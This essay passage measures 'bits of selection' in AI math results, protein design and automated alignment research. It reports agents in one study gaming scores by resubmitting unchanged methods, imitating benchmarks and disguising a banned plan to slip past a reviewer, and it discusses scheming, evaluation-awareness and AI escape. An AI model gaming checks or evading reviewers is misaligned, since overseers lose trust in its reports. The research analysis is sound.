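The clearest counts come from problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs them, chose the 68 open conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

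OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, at a cost of $405. But the test had accidentally allowed it about twice the intended budget because its prices were not yet public, so Adamczewski and Bloom later removed the third solution.

Two successes in 68 attempts is about 5 bits of selection per solution. This is the right figure if a solution to any of the problems would be welcome, but repeated attempts are more informative if a particular problem needs solving. Adamczewski and Bloom made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup, and raised the number of solved problems to five.

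| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Bits of selection between attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 1 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | About 0 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | About 0 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 1.6 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 1.6 | $617 |

In Problem 1, for example, Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18, how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest of the first n is half of 2ⁿ. He conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as anyone likes if n is large enough.

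All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the money was spent on failed attempts. Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other problems, with two to five tries at each, and solved none. If the attempts were independent, its average chance of success on them was below about 1.7%, which corresponds to at least 5.8 bits of selection. But five failures on a single problem are compatible with a 45% chance of success, so they are weak evidence of how hard that problem is.

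The table also leaves out selection within each attempt. In 72 hours, Astra could try an idea, test it in Lean or with mathematical software, and abandon it for another. If it abandoned 1,000 ideas in a typical attempt, that selection would come to about 10 bits.

Some attempts may have failed because of the difficulty of formalizing proofs in Lean rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model that found a similar proof could easily use up its $300 budget before it finished formalizing it.

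### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

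That is one family for every 11 problems, or about 3.4 bits. The estimate is rough because a family can cover more than one problem and the fixed procedure may itself try many approaches. International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that OpenAI also left out results it did not judge significant, so some of the missing problems may not have been failures.

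Most earlier announcements don't give enough information to estimate, even roughly, how much selection was used. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that report successes but not the number of attempts "a numerator without a denominator". For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, put the cost of finding ten major results at roughly $2,000 in total, but did not say how many problems the model had tried.

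The number of attempts also can't be worked out from the amount spent. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) covers allegations by two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about US$15 million on computing to find its claimed solution. OpenAI denies the allegations. Even if the figure is right, it could have paid for a single attempt or for 50,000 attempts at $300 each.

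The estimate of 3.4 bits also assumes that the results are correct. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. People have to check the rest, and some of the papers may be hard to read. One mathematician quoted in Information Age found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he were its editor.

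By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, 12 more than Astra had solved, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. A count of Astra's failures in September would have been a poor guide to how much selection the next system would need on those problems, because that system had a better starting distribution.

### Familiar methods or unusual ones

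A system restricted to near-human behavior might have found these proofs with a modest amount of selection if they rearrange familiar steps, but it might not have if they use steps that mathematicians would hardly ever take.

Adamczewski and Bloom think this is hard to judge. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, all famous problems that mathematicians had written many papers about. But even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

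Bloom's summaries of Astra's five solutions mostly describe familiar tools. He calls the arguments for problems 74 and 126 elementary. He considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and people have yet to establish how it relates to earlier work. The proof of problem 548, a conjecture about networks from 1962, is "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same orderings in two ways. Mathematicians use this technique all the time, yet in 64 years nobody had used it to settle the full conjecture. So a short proof made of ordinary steps can still be very rare in human work.

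Two of the problems could be solved in more than one way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. As with AlphaGo's 37th move, a count based on one particular solution would overstate the selection needed to find any solution.

These results also bear on Yudkowsky's expectation in 2021 that GPT-5 would probably not write sound science papers. Early evidence supports him. An OpenAI vice-president credited GPT-5 with solving ten open Erdős problems when it had only found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* reports that later models in the series, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro, did resolve many of these problems.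 But this is weaker evidence against his view of science than it may seem, because he had already made an exception for proofs.

Counting attempts at the answers also leaves out the work of choosing and stating the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. Every system that attempted Bloom's set received 68 questions that an expert had picked from 652, with each conjecture already stated precisely.

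### Proteins and the enzyme dispute

The starting distribution also matters a great deal outside mathematics, for example in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Picking one particular sequence from random ones would take 432 bits of selection. A biologist needs far fewer, because many different sequences can do the same job.

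A researcher who wants a protein that sticks to a certain virus can screen a huge library of random variants, or she can test a few designs from a generative model trained on natural proteins. Suppose, for illustration, that one random variant in a billion sticks to the virus, and that one design in ten does. Screening the library then takes 30 bits of selection, and testing the designs takes 3.3. Both methods could end with the same protein. The second needs 27 fewer bits because evolution had already selected the proteins in the model's training data.

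That advantage doesn't guarantee safety. Most natural proteins are harmless to people, but some, such as those in snake venom, are toxic. A test for whether a protein sticks to a virus doesn't measure whether it also sticks to something in the patient. A designer who wanted to use Taylor's bound would have to estimate the average harm from the model's designs. Biologists' record of screening libraries safely wouldn't help with that estimate, because it covers their laboratory work and not which molecules they later give to patients.

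People can also disagree about the starting point. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said in The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Nobody can say how many bits of selection the discovery took without a count of the ideas that Claude or the group rejected.

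Even with a count of the plausible explanations, the dispute would affect how to divide the credit. Suppose there were originally a million and the group's four years of work had reduced them to ten. Claude would then have supplied 3.3 of the 20 bits needed to select one. If it had started from the published literature alone, it might have supplied nearly all of them.

### What a verifier changes

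FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Erdős attempts all had an easy way to check each candidate. A proof checker lets a user benefit from very strong selection because it almost never accepts an incorrect proof. If one attempt in a million is a correct proof and the checker accepts one incorrect attempt in a billion, 99.9% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

It also leaves less room for hidden harm, so how rarely humans would produce something matters much less for a proof than for a business plan or a new drug.

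Even so, a strong search may find faults in the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against six kinds of cheating, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or turning off one of Lean's checks. They compile each submission in an isolated environment and recheck the whole proof from the beginning. Checkers written for a single problem are more fragile. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its sets because their checkers were not reliable enough at recognizing correct solutions. It adds a solution accepted by a checker to that set's main score only after a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

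No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a system resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of the problems used the word "density", which has several definitions. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

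Without a formal proof, checking a result takes a lot of expert work. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews.

Engineering tests and laboratory assays fall between a proof checker and an expert's opinion in reliability. They are often accurate about what they measure, such as how fast a program runs or how strongly a protein binds, and they can support a lot of selection for it. They don't protect against effects nobody thought to measure, like the errors that got past Bun's million checks.

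When a task's results can be evaluated only by human judgment, a few bits of selection can be too many. At the strictest setting in Ought's experiment, judges were about ten times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. If only one claim in 1,000 had been true, they would still have accepted about 100 false claims for every true one. They would have had to accept no more than about one in 2,400 false claims for even half of the accepted claims to be true.

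## Does alignment research need more than human-range work?

If limited optimization were enough for alignment research, it would not have to be enough for every other important task. People could use mild systems to work out how to make stronger systems safe, then give the stronger systems the tasks that need more optimization. But alignment research often has no verifier as reliable as a proof checker, so people may have to judge the results themselves.

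### How good the researcher has to be

In 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued for building a minimal viable product for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. OpenAI then set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which is covered in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy human-level researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it starts improving itself.

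In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets a similar standard. He wants AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and he thinks it is much easier. He accepts that it may not be enough. If no amount of top-human-level research could solve the problem, people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

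A limited optimizer might meet this standard with little selection. Matching the best of 1,000 alignment researchers would take about 10 bits if the base distribution described the work of all of them, and none if it described only the best one's work. Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, whom he calls Bob, so closely that people would trust it to act like Bob even on questions where they couldn't check its answers. He thinks it is a very open question whether this would work, partly because Bob has produced a limited amount of work for a system to learn from. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, so any base distribution would rest on little data.

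### Experimental and conceptual work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some alignment work aims to improve a metric, such as by reducing how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Some resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test that interpretation with more experiments. He is fairly optimistic about automating both, because people have a good record of judging science and can run experiments on AI models at computer speed.

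Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual. It includes developing approaches that nobody can test yet, clarifying what agency is, and assembling the overall argument that a system is safe. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy, where disagreements can last for centuries. He expects building a safe superintelligence to require such work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first top-level automated researcher without major conceptual advances.

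That researcher could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory could use the model to reproduce them. If a method of supervision worked there, it might also work in other fields where the supervisors know less than the AI.

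In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that experimental work also depends on difficult judgments. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. The agents' final product is an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly, because that would require giving the system a chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and judge how much the result reveals about how it would act when the stakes are real.

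Alignment researchers also have to combine many results. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten fail together is about 5%. Researchers could therefore be far too confident in the overall conclusion even if every study reports its own experiment correctly.

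Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety argument is partly conceptual. They differ mainly in how much they expect people to manage without AI help. Most of the early work can be experimental if people can judge the first few systems well enough themselves. But if even the first safety assessment depends on judgments that people get systematically wrong, more experiments may only make them more confident in a mistake.

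### When the score is a human judgment

Leike told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He had earlier asked what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 alignment ideas sampled from a future language model would look like. Choosing the best idea would be 6.6 bits of selection with 100 samples and 20 bits with 1,000,000, if people could tell which was best.

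In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth doubts that people who don't understand alignment could outsource the research to an AI. He compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. People who don't understand a field can't tell its experts from its charlatans. For the same reason, he argues, they can't reliably prompt a model to imitate an alignment expert, or reward it when it writes like one. They also can't fix their mistakes by trial and error, because they don't notice them.

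Selecting harder can make this problem worse. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is correct and important, and that reviewers rate these ideas above ordinary ones. Suppose also that one idea in 10,000 is wrong but so persuasive that reviewers rate it even higher. The reviewers choose the highest-rated idea.

| Ideas sampled | Bits of selection | Chance that the top-rated idea is correct |
|---|---|---|
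| 100 | 6.6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 57% |
| 2,400 | 11.2 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | Practically zero |

At first, more ideas give the reviewers a better chance of finding a correct one. Beyond about 2,400 ideas, adding more mainly makes it more likely that they include a persuasive mistake. All these amounts of selection are within the 20-bit safety margin used earlier, so in this example the reviewers' judgment fails before the bound on hidden harm becomes too weak. A false safety argument that convinces everyone may also be the most harmful thing an alignment researcher could produce.

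Wentworth mainly advises people to learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even incomplete knowledge to help, and the example supports him. If reviewers learned to reject nine in ten of the persuasive mistakes, their best chance of choosing a correct idea would rise from 72% to 95%, with about 4,600 ideas.

A review published with his essay replies that understanding an idea is generally easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. Leike similarly argued that if people can't recognize a good proposal, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from humans. Both replies are effective against the claim that reviewers can't judge at all, but weaker against the problem in the table, where reviewers judge fairly well and still choose badly when they have too many ideas to choose from.

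Human reviewers also benefit from knowing something about the author. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but may lack it about an AI. A quantilizer with a human base distribution would preserve some of this evidence, but selection would weaken it. If one in 10,000 human papers were written to deceive readers, 10 bits of selection could raise that share to as much as about one in ten.

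Reviewers' approval is an unreliable score even when people do the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. One committee's approval is therefore 2 bits of selection by its own standard but only 1 bit by the other committee's, because it doubles a paper's chance of acceptance there from about a quarter to about a half.

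Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be harder to judge than human research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, and that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being evaluated. Limited optimization could help with both problems, because a system that stays close to human work should make mistakes that are more familiar to reviewers and do less to exploit their blind spots.

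The review of Wentworth's essay suggests that a form of debate using quantilizers is perhaps the best hope of dealing with a deceptive AI expert, though only under some favorable assumptions. Quantilizers limit how hard each debater searches for a winning argument, which should make the debaters less likely to find one that works by fooling the judge.

### Whether the research itself is dangerous

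Yudkowsky has asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones. He also objects that a system able to outpace human alignment researchers would already be dangerous. This second objection would apply even if people could judge alignment arguments perfectly.

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of top-level alignment research. So the research ability should appear no later than the ability to escape, but the two could appear together. Ngo expected the research ability to come first, because he thought research took less large-scale planning than seizing power.

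Human researchers do today's alignment research without being able to take over the world. But they haven't solved the problem, so their example doesn't show that the remaining work can be done as safely. It would support Ngo's view if that work is mostly more experiments like today's, but an AI that only matches human researchers won't be enough if the work requires an insight that no human could reach.

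### Automated researchers with tests to improve on

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) largely avoided the problem of human judgment by choosing ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model.

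An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score combining three to five benchmarks. If a method failed to improve even one of these, it scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method was also disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

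The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on an extra benchmark the agents didn't know about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But the improvements were far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

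When the agents optimized for only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. A model can do better on a single test by learning its quirks, but it is harder to do better on four different tests without changing the behavior they all measure.

The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and choosing the best of 150 takes about 7.2 bits of selection. As with FunSearch, this number measures how many attempts were made, not how unusual the winning method was. Most of the methods were conventional. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones.

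Chen and colleagues also ran a version that accepted only methods an AI judge considered novel. These methods scored at least as well as the conventional ones. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So unusual ideas can help with this kind of work, but the agents didn't have to look for them to make progress on all ten failures.

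### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could. The agents' result is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

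The difference in the number of ideas alone could explain the result. The researchers contributed about four ideas per failure. If every idea's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the agents' best of 150 would beat the researchers' best of four 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests about 82% of the time. So the result is good evidence that agents can produce and test many useful ideas, but weak evidence that their ideas are better than people's.

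That may be all Leike's proposal needs, since part of its appeal is that machines can try more ideas. At the quoted rate of $4 per agent per hour, a 48-hour search by five agents costs about $960, excluding the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, although they had read the human literature in both cases.

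Some agents tried to game the score. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a banned plan to get it past a reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor was an AI system and may have missed some cases.

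In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what Leike proposed, because a weaker system was helping to align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

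Choosing the best of 50 takes only about 5.6 bits of optimization. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit. The experiment also doesn't show that a chain of such steps would stay reliable as each system became more capable than the last.

### Agents with an open-ended question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research with no benchmark to improve. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to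 detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled nearly all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and ended up with narrow negative results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five.

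These agents therefore had little trouble producing plausible ideas or carrying out ordinary steps, but they were bad at deciding which ideas deserved more work. The same kind of choice determined how well the relay teams did on Ought's puzzles. If competent researchers usually choose well, a better imitation of them could fix the problem without much selection. If only a few exceptional researchers do, the base distribution would have to come from their work.

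The experiment did not test how much choosing the best of many papers could help, because each question led to only one reviewed paper. Two rejections alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The very low grades make such a high rate unlikely, and GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question. Still, the best of 100 papers might be much better than either of these two, if someone could identify it.

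The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. This suggests that AI reviews might be useful for selecting research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. An agent that can choose among reviewers may favor the most lenient one even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

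Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the reviews. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the human experts complained that the papers were hard to follow. This is mildly reassuring about how current agents behave without heavy selection, but developers had not chosen these papers from thousands for their persuasiveness. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit.

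### Alignment work still to be tested

Most of the work that Chen and colleagues automated consists of improving a number. The personas question is closer to ordinary science. Neither experiment asked agents to do the conceptual work that Carlsmith considers hardest to judge, such as devising an approach for systems that don't exist yet or deciding whether all the evidence together shows that one is safe.

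Some experimental work is also out of reach of the method Chen and colleagues used. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered. Other failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, which makes every attempt slow. Five agents in parallel can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If each run took three days, the same 150 runs would take 90 days.

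Researchers could measure how much selection human judgment can support. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. For example, non-experts could choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI-written answers, and experts could then grade their choices. If quality stopped improving beyond 100 answers, the non-experts' judgment would support only about 6.6 bits of selection on that task. This method needs experts who agree on the right answers, but alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work in their field is good.
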